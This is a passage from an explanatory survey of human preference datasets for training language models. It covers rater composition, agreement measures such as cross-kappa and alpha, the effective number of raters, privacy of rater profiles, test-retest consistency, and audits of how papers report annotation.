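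Quality checks can also change the rater pool. Community Alignment removed more than 350 people for failing attention tests or other checks, including reviews of their written explanations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people from DICES-350, including some who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Neither project gives disagreement with other raters as a reason for removal, so these checks should inflate agreement much less than NVIDIA's filters did. But Community Alignment's raters had to write their explanations in English even if they worked in another language, so the reviews may have disproportionately removed raters who were less fluent in English.

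### Why profiles need shared items

To tell whether one group judges differently from another, researchers need to know who supplied the labels and whether people disagree about the same item. A dataset therefore needs both rater profiles and items rated by more than one person.

If older participants in PRISM gave a model lower scores than younger ones did, they might dislike its style, or they might ask it harder questions. The second explanation is plausible because Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked more about elections and travel. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is weak on that topic. GPT-4 would then score worse with men even if men and women wanted the same answers.

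Adjusting for topic helps only if the categories capture everything relevant about the prompts. Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who happened to ask the same thing. One cluster of prompts about whether God exists included seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Preferences still differed when the conversation was the same, which is good evidence of real disagreement, but such overlap is too rare to be used to measure how much groups differ in general.

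Comparing whole datasets creates the same problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred the response that agreed more with the user over the one that agreed less, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public website for comparing models) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment.

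Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative raters may be less inclined to reward inappropriate agreement. That could be true, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. In Community Alignment, the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, so raters had fewer chances to favor the more agreeable one. Having both kinds of raters judge the same pairs would test this much better.

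### Agreement within and across groups

With shared items, an analyst can calculate agreement separately for pairs of raters from the same group and pairs from different groups. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) introduced a coefficient for the second kind, called cross-kappa. Its original purpose was to compare two runs of the same labeling task, but the runs can also be two groups of people:

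cross-kappa = 1 − d_o / d_e

The observed disagreement d_o is the average disagreement over all pairs of labels on the same item, with one label from each group. The expected disagreement d_e is the average over all pairs with one label from each group, whether or not the labels are on the same item. Cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa when each group has one rater and the categories are unordered.

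Suppose three younger and three older raters judge ten comparisons, choosing the left (L) or right (R) response in each. Raters in the same age group always agree with each other.

| Number of comparisons | Younger raters | Older raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | LLL | LLL |
| 2 | RRR | RRR |
| 3 | LLL | RRR |
| 3 | RRR | LLL |

Alpha within each group is 1. The two groups disagree on six of the ten comparisons, so d_o is 0.6. Both groups choose L half the time, so d_e is 0.5 and cross-kappa is −0.2. For overall alpha, each of the six contested comparisons contributes 2 × 3 × 3 / 5 = 3.6 to the disagreement. D_o is therefore 21.6/60 = 0.36, D_e is 0.508, and alpha is 0.29.

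Six raters with no group differences could also have an overall alpha of 0.29 because the comparisons were hard. Agreement within groups and agreement across groups would then both be around 0.29, instead of 1 and −0.2.

Overall alpha also depends on how many raters come from each group, even if nobody changes a single judgment:

| Raters in the pool | Agreement | Overall alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 3 younger, 3 older | 64% | 0.29 |
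| 5 younger, 1 older | 80% | 0.61 |
| 6 younger | 100% | 1 |

A developer could therefore raise alpha by recruiting a narrower range of people, so alpha is hard to interpret when a paper doesn't report who the raters were. A low alpha may partly reflect a broad pool of raters.

*GRASP (2023)*, a framework for analyzing disagreement, divides agreement within a group by agreement across groups to get a group association index. A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The ratio is hard to interpret when agreement across groups is close to zero or negative, as in the example, so reports should also include both components. The share of each label in each group is also useful because cross-kappa, like Cohen's kappa, can be higher when one group uses a label much more often than the other.

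DICES-350 has enough overlap for this kind of analysis. On every conversation, its 22 Latino raters form 231 pairs with each other and 1,804 pairs with the other 82 raters. An analyst can calculate agreement for each set, then shuffle the group labels among the raters many times to see how often chance produces an equally large gap. GRASP uses permutation tests of this kind. All 350 of a rater's judgments should keep the same label in each shuffle, because they reflect the same person's habits.

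Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups, and the result depended on the measure. On a standard reliability coefficient, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. On two simpler measures, the share of raters who chose the most popular answer and how far the answers were from an even split, white raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. Neither simpler measure corrects for chance, so a group that called nearly everything safe would score well on both. High agreement within a group also doesn't mean that it disagrees with other groups, since Latino raters could agree as closely with white raters as with each other.

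### How much groups differ

The largest study to report group differences is HUMAINE. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), three researchers at Prolific, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, two at a time, in conversation. They recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each of 22 groups.

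Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. The groups were of similar size, so random error should have moved ranks about equally for all three attributes. The larger shift for age is unlikely to be just noise.

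It is less clear what the shift measures. Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have tested the models on different tasks. Rank differences can also exaggerate small gaps in quality, since Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable. Older participants called more ties, which the paper describes as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, though the tie rate rose by only 2.8 percentage points, from 9.7% to 12.5%.

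The YouGov survey is better on this point because its participants judged the same items. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, giving about 5,000 judgments per prompt. The researchers wrote or edited three responses to each prompt, two of them favoring opposite values, such as tradition and secular reasoning. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the countries differed little from one another. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were not political.

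But that analysis leaves out every choice of a fourth option, a standard response from Meta's Llama model. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with Italians, French and Brazilians in between. A 26-point gap in a sample this large is not chance, so participants in different countries did differ in how much they liked the standard response. The difference could come from the participants themselves or from the translations, since Indian participants read the responses in Hindi or English.

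Identical averages are weak evidence that groups agree. In the example with six raters, younger and older raters both chose L half the time, but they disagreed on six of ten comparisons. A study that finds the same average support in every group still needs to compare the groups item by item.

The evidence so far suggests that age and country sometimes matter, but that most of the variation is between individuals within the same group. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in PRISM, where models' rankings changed with participants' region but also differed considerably between random samples of 100 people. Some of the variation between PRISM's participants may come from people using the slider inconsistently.

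### Small groups and many tests

The number of raters in a group limits these comparisons more than the number of labels does. In DICES-350, the multiracial raters' 4,550 judgments on each question came from only 13 people. Suppose the share of conversations a rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across raters. The difference between the 22 Latino raters and the 25 white raters would then have a standard error of 4.4 points, so a gap of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance, however many conversations they judged.

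With very few raters, even a perfect split between younger and older raters is weak evidence that the groups differ. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so an even split among three younger and three older raters would match age by chance one time in ten. With eight raters, four in each group, the chance would be one in 35.

Ten raters per item may also be too few to study groups on individual items. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had ten people choose between two courses of action in each of 2,262 scenarios. If a group made up a fifth of the raters and scenarios were assigned at random, the group would supply an average of two labels per scenario, and none in 11% of scenarios. This is enough to estimate the group's average across all scenarios, but not to identify the scenarios on which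 the group disagrees with other people.

Testing many groups also raises the risk of false positives. Crossing gender, age and ethnicity divides the 104 raters in DICES-350 into 30 groups with an average of 3.5 people. Testing each group on all 16 safety questions would require 480 tests, and about 24 would be significant at the 5% level even if no group differed. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few comparisons in advance or by correcting for the number of tests.

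In PRISM, 11% of the coefficients relating people's background to their choice of topic were significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about 1%, so background clearly has some influence on what people discuss. But roughly one in eleven of the significant results is probably a false positive, and we can't tell which from the tests.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a gap. With thousands of raters, a two-point gap can be significant and still too small to affect which model a developer would choose. Publishing the gap with a confidence interval lets readers judge both its size and its significance.

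### The effective number of raters

A long list of raters can hide the fact that a few people did most of the work. The effective number of raters corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_N²)

Here s_i is the share of all labels that rater i supplied. If everyone supplies the same share, the effective number of raters equals the actual number. If one of ten raters supplies half the labels and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective number is 3.6.

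At one stage of Anthropic's early data collection, about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the labels, so the effective number of raters was at most 31, no matter how many other people took part. In DICES-350 it is exactly 104, because every rater judged every item. PRISM asked each person for six conversations, so its effective number of raters, calculated from each person's share of the conversations, should be close to 1,396.

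Community Alignment's busiest rater completed 249 conversations of up to four turns each, and so supplied at most 0.43% of the comparisons. The effective number of raters is at least 1 divided by the largest share, which gives a minimum of 234. It is probably much higher, since the median rater supplied 67 comparisons and the average was 65. Anyone can calculate the exact figure from the released data.

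The effective number of raters determines how much a dataset's averages depend on which people took part. Suppose raters differ in how often they choose the shorter response, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the raters are a random sample, the dataset's average rate has a standard error of about 15 divided by the square root of the effective number, which is 2.7 points for 31 raters and 0.4 for 1,396. Collecting more labels from the same 31 people would not reduce the 2.7-point error.

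Demographic tables can be misleading for the same reason. If half the raters are women but each man labels three times as much as each woman, women supply a quarter of the labels. A developer should report each group's share of the labels as well as its share of the raters, and could give an effective number for each group. The effective number still would not measure diversity, because a hundred students at one university who each label the same amount have an effective number of 100.

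### Privacy

The details that make rater composition useful to report can also identify people. PRISM records six age bands and 75 countries of birth, which allow 900 combinations for 1,500 people even when counting only two genders. Many participants come from the same few countries, so many of the others are probably the only person with their combination. The survey also releases people's own descriptions of their ethnicity, with 264 different wordings, and of their religion, with 137.

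PRISM's conversations make identifying a rater more harmful, because people discussed abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. Someone who recognized a colleague from a profile could read all of that person's conversations, since the ID code that links a rater's labels also links their conversations.

To protect participants' privacy, Kirk and colleagues told them that the data would become public, let them decline any demographic question, and gave them 14 days to withdraw. They checked all 167 participant-written texts that software had flagged for personal information, and found none. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants, and the researchers promise to handle later requests for removal. They acknowledge that a risk remains. The ban works only if users obey it, and removing a record does not delete copies already downloaded.

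DICES poses less risk because its raters only judged conversations that other people had written. The raters signed a consent form covering detailed demographics and could decline any question. The demographic categories are also broader, with three age groups instead of PRISM's six. Some combinations of categories still contain very few people, so a coworker who knew that someone had taken part might recognize that person in the data.

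For datasets like DICES, releasing random rater codes without profiles carries little risk, and these codes are enough to calculate alpha and the effective number of raters. If raters wrote their own prompts, even the codes carry some risk, because they link together everything a person wrote.

Rater profiles require more caution, and developers can publish totals instead of individual records. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotator demographics and uses DICES as an example. A developer could also calculate agreement within and across groups internally and publish the results, leaving out groups small enough to expose someone. Outsiders could not then try other groupings or check the calculation, but approved researchers could if the developer gave them the full profiles under a confidentiality agreement.

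OpenAI's anonymous surveys protected its raters' privacy more fully, but nobody can use them to check whether the American and Filipino contractors preferred different responses.

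## PRISM and PluriHarms re-examined: do raters agree with themselves?

A rater's profile doesn't show whether that person would make the same choice again next week. Agreement between raters is little help here either, since people can disagree because of stable views or on a whim. Showing one person the same comparison twice helps distinguish the two.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked 82 people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the most divisive choice, 53% of answers favored one patient and 47% the other, so two people agreed only about half the time. But people made their own usual choice 86% of the time. Allowing for differences in how consistent people were, two answers from the same person would match about 80%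 of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly stable views.

Agreement between raters sets a lower limit on self-agreement. The rule for alphas between groups also applies when each rater's repeated answers are treated as a group. If labels are balanced and the random variation in raters' answers is independent, raters who agree with each other 63% of the time must match their own earlier choices at least 63% of the time, and could match them every time.

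Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator analyzed recurring phrases of medieval Latin weeks or months apart and gave them the same analysis at least 99% of the time, but a second annotator might still have applied the rules differently.

### Searching for accidental repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and *PluriHarms*, neither of which was designed to measure it. PRISM raters used a 100-point slider. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

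The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The cutoff for similarity was 0.9 in PRISM and a looser 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
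|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs. But the 56.4% comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, described in an appendix, and PRISM's design suggests that most of these pair two models' answers to the same prompt. *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that PRISM has 8,011 conversations, each of which began with ratings of up to four models' answers to one prompt. Those openings alone could supply up to 48,066 pairs with identical prompts. If they make up most of the pool, the 56.4% mainly measures how often people scored two different answers differently, which shows a preference rather than inconsistency.

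The smaller pool has a similar problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses, and 44 of those came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues restricted their closer analysis to these 44, so differences in the prompts or responses can't explain the inconsistency. However, they did not count the exact repeats that people scored consistently. The 44 could be anywhere from 7% to 100% of all exact repeats in the pool, so PRISM still has no test-retest rate.

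Even an exact repeat of a reply may have looked different to the rater, because PRISM participants scored replies side by side. An ordinary greeting could deserve a higher score next to three bad replies.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types, each with its own test. They would train on genuine preferences, discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, and fix the task where it produces artifacts.

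| Type | What the rater is doing | Proposed test | PRISM example | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a preference | Repeat the item in a later session | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view from whatever stands out | Reword the item but keep its meaning | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a story, scored 100 and 50 | 32% |
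| Measurement artifact | Misreading the task or not paying attention | Vary the order, and look for illogical scores | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Check that it survives the other tests | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

The percentages in the last column come from the researchers' judgment, not from these tests. All 44 cases had failed the same test, repetition, so the researchers classified them by reading the content and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. The paper treats the link between content and type as support for the taxonomy, but content was one of the criteria for assigning the types. The paper also doesn't report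 how often coders agreed. The 57% is therefore better read as the share of erratic scores that fell on trivial or factual exchanges.

### Similar prompts that should get different scores

Inconsistency is harder to detect in PluriHarms because its similar prompts often differ in harmfulness by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two.

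Only seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity cutoff. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that four differed in how harmful they were. In one of those four, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asked the same about teenagers. The 35.7% inconsistency rate includes all seven pairs. Of the 240 "inconsistencies", 106 came from people who gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, which counts as consistent according to the paper's own appendix.

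The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. On these, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. The strongest evidence comes from two requests for help reverse-engineering an app. Their average scores were nearly equal (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The evidence from two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems is weaker because one averaged 15 points higher, so raters as a group seem to have thought that "ignoring alarms" made it worse. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that independent checks would help.

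### What filtering out inconsistent raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points, but the details in their paper support smaller figures.

The 13.19-point figure is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by half that gap, about 6.6 points. For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time. Using only consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only inconsistent raters flipped 11. The 18.6% figure matches only the sum of these flips, 28 of 150. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some labels, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.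 A comparison with random halves would show how many flips are due to inconsistency.

The filter also measured consistency without repeated items, by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. Suppose two prompts concern privacy, one harmless and one invasive. A rater who scores them 5 and 90 looks inconsistent, while one who scores both 90 looks stable. The first rater is reading more carefully and will also have a lower average. This could explain at least part of the paper's finding that "inconsistent" raters are more permissive.

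Removing raters can also remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether demographics, politics or psychological traits predicted inconsistency and found only small effects, so the filter probably doesn't change the demographic mix much. But it removes the half of the raters who saw less harm. A repeat test would show whether those raters were careless or more lenient. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

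### People who judged the same item twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that language researchers rarely report annotators' self-agreement, and argue that they should report it alongside agreement between annotators.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the closest measurement for chatbot preferences. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, written with or without personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, for an alpha of about 0.36. The 95% interval for the 68% figure is roughly 57% to 79% if the comparisons were independent, and wider if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to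 the other response.

People repeated 74% of their "much better" choices but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons that had a preferred response. It is plausible that people repeat strong preferences more often, but with 75 comparisons a gap of 15 points could easily be chance.

If 68% self-agreement were typical, it would weaken the view that most disagreement reflects differences in taste. In PreferRead, the re-annotation of Anthropic's helpfulness data, different people disagreed on about 37.5% of comparisons. If raters contradicted themselves on 32%, that inconsistency would account for most of the disagreement. The two studies used different people and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

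*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured agreement both between annotators and within each annotator on one task, identifying techniques of social influence in texts. Annotators labeled the same texts before and after a long stretch of other annotation. Alpha was about 0.32 between annotators and 0.44 between the same person's two rounds. Stable differences between people can explain roughly the 0.12 gap between these figures, while changes in each person's own labels account for the larger gap between 0.44 and 1. Some of those changes may have come from learning. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than non-experts (0.39).

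Other results depend heavily on the measure:

- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some again in reverse order. Every repeat was within one point of the original, but two random scores would be that close 52% of the time.
- Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. When people both scored and ranked four models in the same session, their top choice matched 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. This compares two ways of asking, not two occasions.
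- In the same study, 92% still endorsed what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. Agreeing with one's own words is easy, and 47% edited them when given the chance.
- For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts and agreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores. The researchers had picked many of the texts because the first scores were far apart, which makes self-agreement look worse than it is.

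### Fatigue, exposure and the rater's state

A rater's answers might also change in a predictable direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters strained by stressful working conditions come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and are slow to suggest practical help. The evidence they cite on strain comes mainly from content moderation.

Their results so far are calculations with assumed values. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the comforting response's chance of winning by 15 percentage points in those labels, its overall win rate rises by 3 points. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

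The proposed audit examines chatbots instead of raters. It would test whether software can reliably measure a comforting style by comparing three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a positive result would not show that raters' strain caused the style. Testing their one prediction about raters, that a preference for comforting responses grows with exposure, requires data that only the companies have.

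*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 between annotators who labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and a kappa 33 points lower when they labeled it more than a day apart. This is consistent with an effect of timing, but the long gaps were concentrated in later batches, and people working at the same moment may have conferred. The study also compared different people, so it cannot show that anyone's own judgment changed.

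### Designing a test-retest study

A better study would draw comparisons at random, show the same people the same prompt and responses again, and count every repeat. It should swap the responses' positions the second time, so that someone who always clicks the left response contradicts themselves every time instead of appearing perfectly consistent. Other raters should judge the same comparisons, so that researchers can separate stable differences between people from changes in each person's own judgments.

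A third session would help distinguish whims from real changes of mind. If people choose on a whim, their first and third answers should match about as often as their first and second, but less often if their views are drifting. Memory can inflate agreement when the sessions are close together, so they should be at least several days apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a project with 10,000 labels, 500 repeats would be enough to estimate overall self-agreement to within about four percentage points. Twenty repeats are too few to judge an individual with confidence, because about 6% of people who clicked at random would still give the same answer both times on at least 14 of the 20.

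Researchers could use the same design to test the effect of strain. Between two sessions, they could randomly assign raters to work on distressing or neutral prompts, then check whether the raters given distressing prompts shifted towards choosing comforting responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such experiments would need ethical review, because distressing material could retraumatize some participants.

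## What audits of published papers find and what existing checklists ask

The gaps in the main preference datasets are common wherever researchers rely on human judgments. Two 2026 audits counted such gaps in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Both found that researchers reported rater agreement less than half the time.

### How often authors report agreement

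In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) covered papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main NLP conferences and in one journal. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then filled in a 26-field form for each annotation task it found, rather than for each paper, because one paper may use experts for one task and students for another. The resulting dataset describes 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

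For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts written by models. They checked each paper against 20 criteria, counting a criterion as met if the paper gave any information on it. The median paper met 7 criteria, only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Some criteria do not apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to meet 15 or 16.

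| What authors reported | Kunilovskaya and colleagues: share of tasks | Mei and colleagues: share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 86% | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 63% | 77% |
| Payment | 56% | 29% |
| Agreement | 40% | 46% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34% | 52% |
| Filtering of labels or annotators | 25% | 6% |
| How disagreements were resolved | 24% | 30% |
| Number of items used to measure agreement | not recorded | 17% |

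Some of the differences come from definitions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted guidelines only if someone could repeat the annotation from them, while Mei and colleagues used a looser standard. Kunilovskaya and colleagues were more lenient about payment, giving credit when authors had annotated their own data for free.

In the larger audit, reporting rates are highest for recruitment (90.4%) and annotators' expertise (86.5%). The expertise figure is misleading because it includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini judged to need no special knowledge. Authors described annotators' level of expertise for only 47% of tasks. They reported language proficiency for 24.0% and training for 18.7%.

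Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not state how often authors reported agreement, but an appendix to their paper lists no agreement metric for 1,605 of the 2,667 tasks, so authors named one for 40%. That rate understates reporting a little, because it includes tasks for which agreement makes no sense, such as those with a single annotator. Leaving out the 303 tasks in which people wrote text raises it to 45%, almost the same as the 46% in the other audit. The appendix also lists agreement values as "reported" for more than 99% of tasks, which is impossible if 60% have no metric and is probably a coding error.

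Mei and colleagues found that 51% of the papers that stated they had more than one annotator reported an agreement figure. These papers seldom gave enough information to judge the figure. About 63% omitted the number of items used to calculate it, compared with 38% of the content analyses from the 1990s that Lombard and colleagues examined.

### Do the audits meet their own standard?

Both audits are content analyses, so the same questions apply to them. To test their form, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people independently code each paper in a smaller set. Before discussing their disagreements, the coders agreed 79.2% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.585. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call this "decent", but the alpha is below Krippendorff's lower threshold of .667.

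The average also hides large differences between fields. Ten of the 25 fields with an alpha reached .667. One of those ten was political orientation, which no paper in the set mentioned, so its reported alpha of 1.000 means little.

| Field | Alpha between people | Agreement between Gemini and the final human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement metric | 0.815 | 84.4% |
| Training | 0.625 | 87.5% |
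| Recruitment | 0.518 | 59.4% |
| Guidelines | 0.328 | 71.9% |
| Filtering | 0.194 | 85.9% |

The last column matters more for the headline percentages, since Gemini produced them. Its labels for guidelines differed from the final human labels on 28% of tasks. If its error rate was the same in the full dataset and every error ran in the same direction, the true share of tasks with usable guidelines could be from 6% to 62%. The errors probably ran both ways and partly cancelled out, but 34.1% is still a rough estimate. The finding on training is more secure, because the same calculation gives a range of 6% to 31%, so even in the worst case most authors didn't report training. For recruitment, Gemini could label the source of annotators incorrectly but still correctly record that the authors had named one.

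The reliability check may also have used papers that were easier than average. Kunilovskaya and colleagues started with 61 papers and kept 41, dropping those where coders could not settle how many annotation tasks there were or where the structure was too complex. NVIDIA's filters had a similar effect on preference labels, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues disclosed their exclusions next to the result. They also published an alpha for every field, their full instructions and a description of the 12 coders, far more than most of the papers they audited.

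Mei and colleagues have a weaker reliability check. It covers five papers from the last round of training, less than 2% of the number they coded. Content analysts ask for at least 50 units or 10%. Three coders matched the consensus of the two lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Later in the paper, Mei and colleagues give a sample paragraph as a model of good reporting, with figures of 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same check. After training, each paper had one coder. A lead author rechecked 105 papers, but they do not report how many codes changed.

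A gap of a few points between two criteria therefore means little in either audit. The main result is more reliable, because two teams using different methods and different papers both found agreement reported a little under half the time. Both audits may also make reporting look better than it is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that their search favors papers that draw attention to human annotation, and Mei and colleagues gave credit for minimal information.

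### How far this carries over to preference data

Neither audit gives separate rates for preference datasets. Only 353 of the 2,667 tasks (13%) involved comparing or ranking items, and many of those were evaluations of finished models. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors who built datasets reported more than authors who evaluated models, so preference datasets published at these conferences may be better documented than the average task.

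But missing agreement figures are harder to calculate afterwards for preference data. The typical evaluation in the audit by Mei and colleagues had three annotators and 170 items. If all three judged the same items, the researchers who ran it could still calculate agreement from the existing labels. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label, so agreement on them can't be calculated.

In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. This earlier survey is closer to the subject but addressed different questions. Almost all of the papers that steered large models used crowdworkers, and at least 13 relied on their own authors for some of the work, such as writing prompts or evaluating the results. Authors who judge their own model's responses may be biased because they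 know which results the team wants.

Many of the most widely used models come from companies whose technical reports never go through conference peer review. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families for answers to ten questions about their human feedback. The survey covers models from InstructGPT in 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Model family | What the documents disclose about hiring and preparing raters |
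|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Number, screening, instructions and demographics for InstructGPT, and nothing for GPT-4 or later |
| Anthropic's Claude | Recruitment and demographics in the 2022 paper, then general statements about working with data platforms |
| Meta's Llama | Screening tests for Llama 2, but no number of raters or demographics, and nothing later |
| Google's Gemini | A statement that some data projects considered diversity |
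| Google's Gemma | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing |

Llama 2's screening tests may have applied only to people who wrote example responses, not to those who compared them. Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy for the decline in reporting on human feedback. Newer reports focus on capabilities and benchmarks, developers may have had little new to say about human feedback, and they increasingly train on feedback generated by models. According to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 reports, most of the data for this stage of training were synthetic. A smaller role for human raters would explain why reports describe them more briefly, but readers cannot tell how much human feedback developers still use.

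Chalkidis graded the documents alone, on a scale from 0 to 4, so the grades have no reliability figure. The broad pattern does not depend on fine distinctions between grades, since anyone can check whether a report describes its raters. A bigger limitation is that none of the ten questions is about agreement. The known agreement figures for these model families, from InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 paper and Llama 2, also date from 2022 or 2023.

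### What existing instruments ask for

Researchers already have many templates for describing data and the people who label them. Some were written for datasets in general:

- Datasheets for Datasets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2018, asks who collected the data, how they were paid, how the data were cleaned and whether the raw version still exists.
- Data statements, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman in the same year, ask for annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and training.
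- CrowdWorkSheets, published by Mark Díaz and colleagues in 2022, asks how annotators were selected, whether the developer analyzed patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the released labels.
- Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, has a responsible-AI vocabulary with fields for the number of labels per item, annotator demographics and the analysis of disagreement.

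The Human Evaluation Datasheet is more detailed. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents its current version as a form with mostly multiple-choice questions, so that readers can compare experiments. Researchers complete one section separately for each quality they ask people to judge, such as fluency or accuracy. There they report the method and result of any agreement check.

Conference checklists are much shorter. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), based its checklist largely on the one that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2021. According to ACL, its section on annotators covers instructions, recruitment, payment, consent, ethics approval and demographics. The NeurIPS checklist covers instructions, payment and ethics approval.

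Medicine and polling have their own reporting standards. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, cover studies that test whether clinicians or instruments give consistent results. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to disclose the exact questions, how they recruited respondents, the sample size, and any exclusions for data quality.

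The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these instruments that is legally binding. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document where their data came from, how many data points they used, and how they cleaned and filtered them. A voluntary code of practice adds the methods and resources used for annotation to this list. Providers give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it, but they must publish a summary of their training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but not from the summary.

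The table shows whether each instrument asks for four things that a reader of preference data would need.

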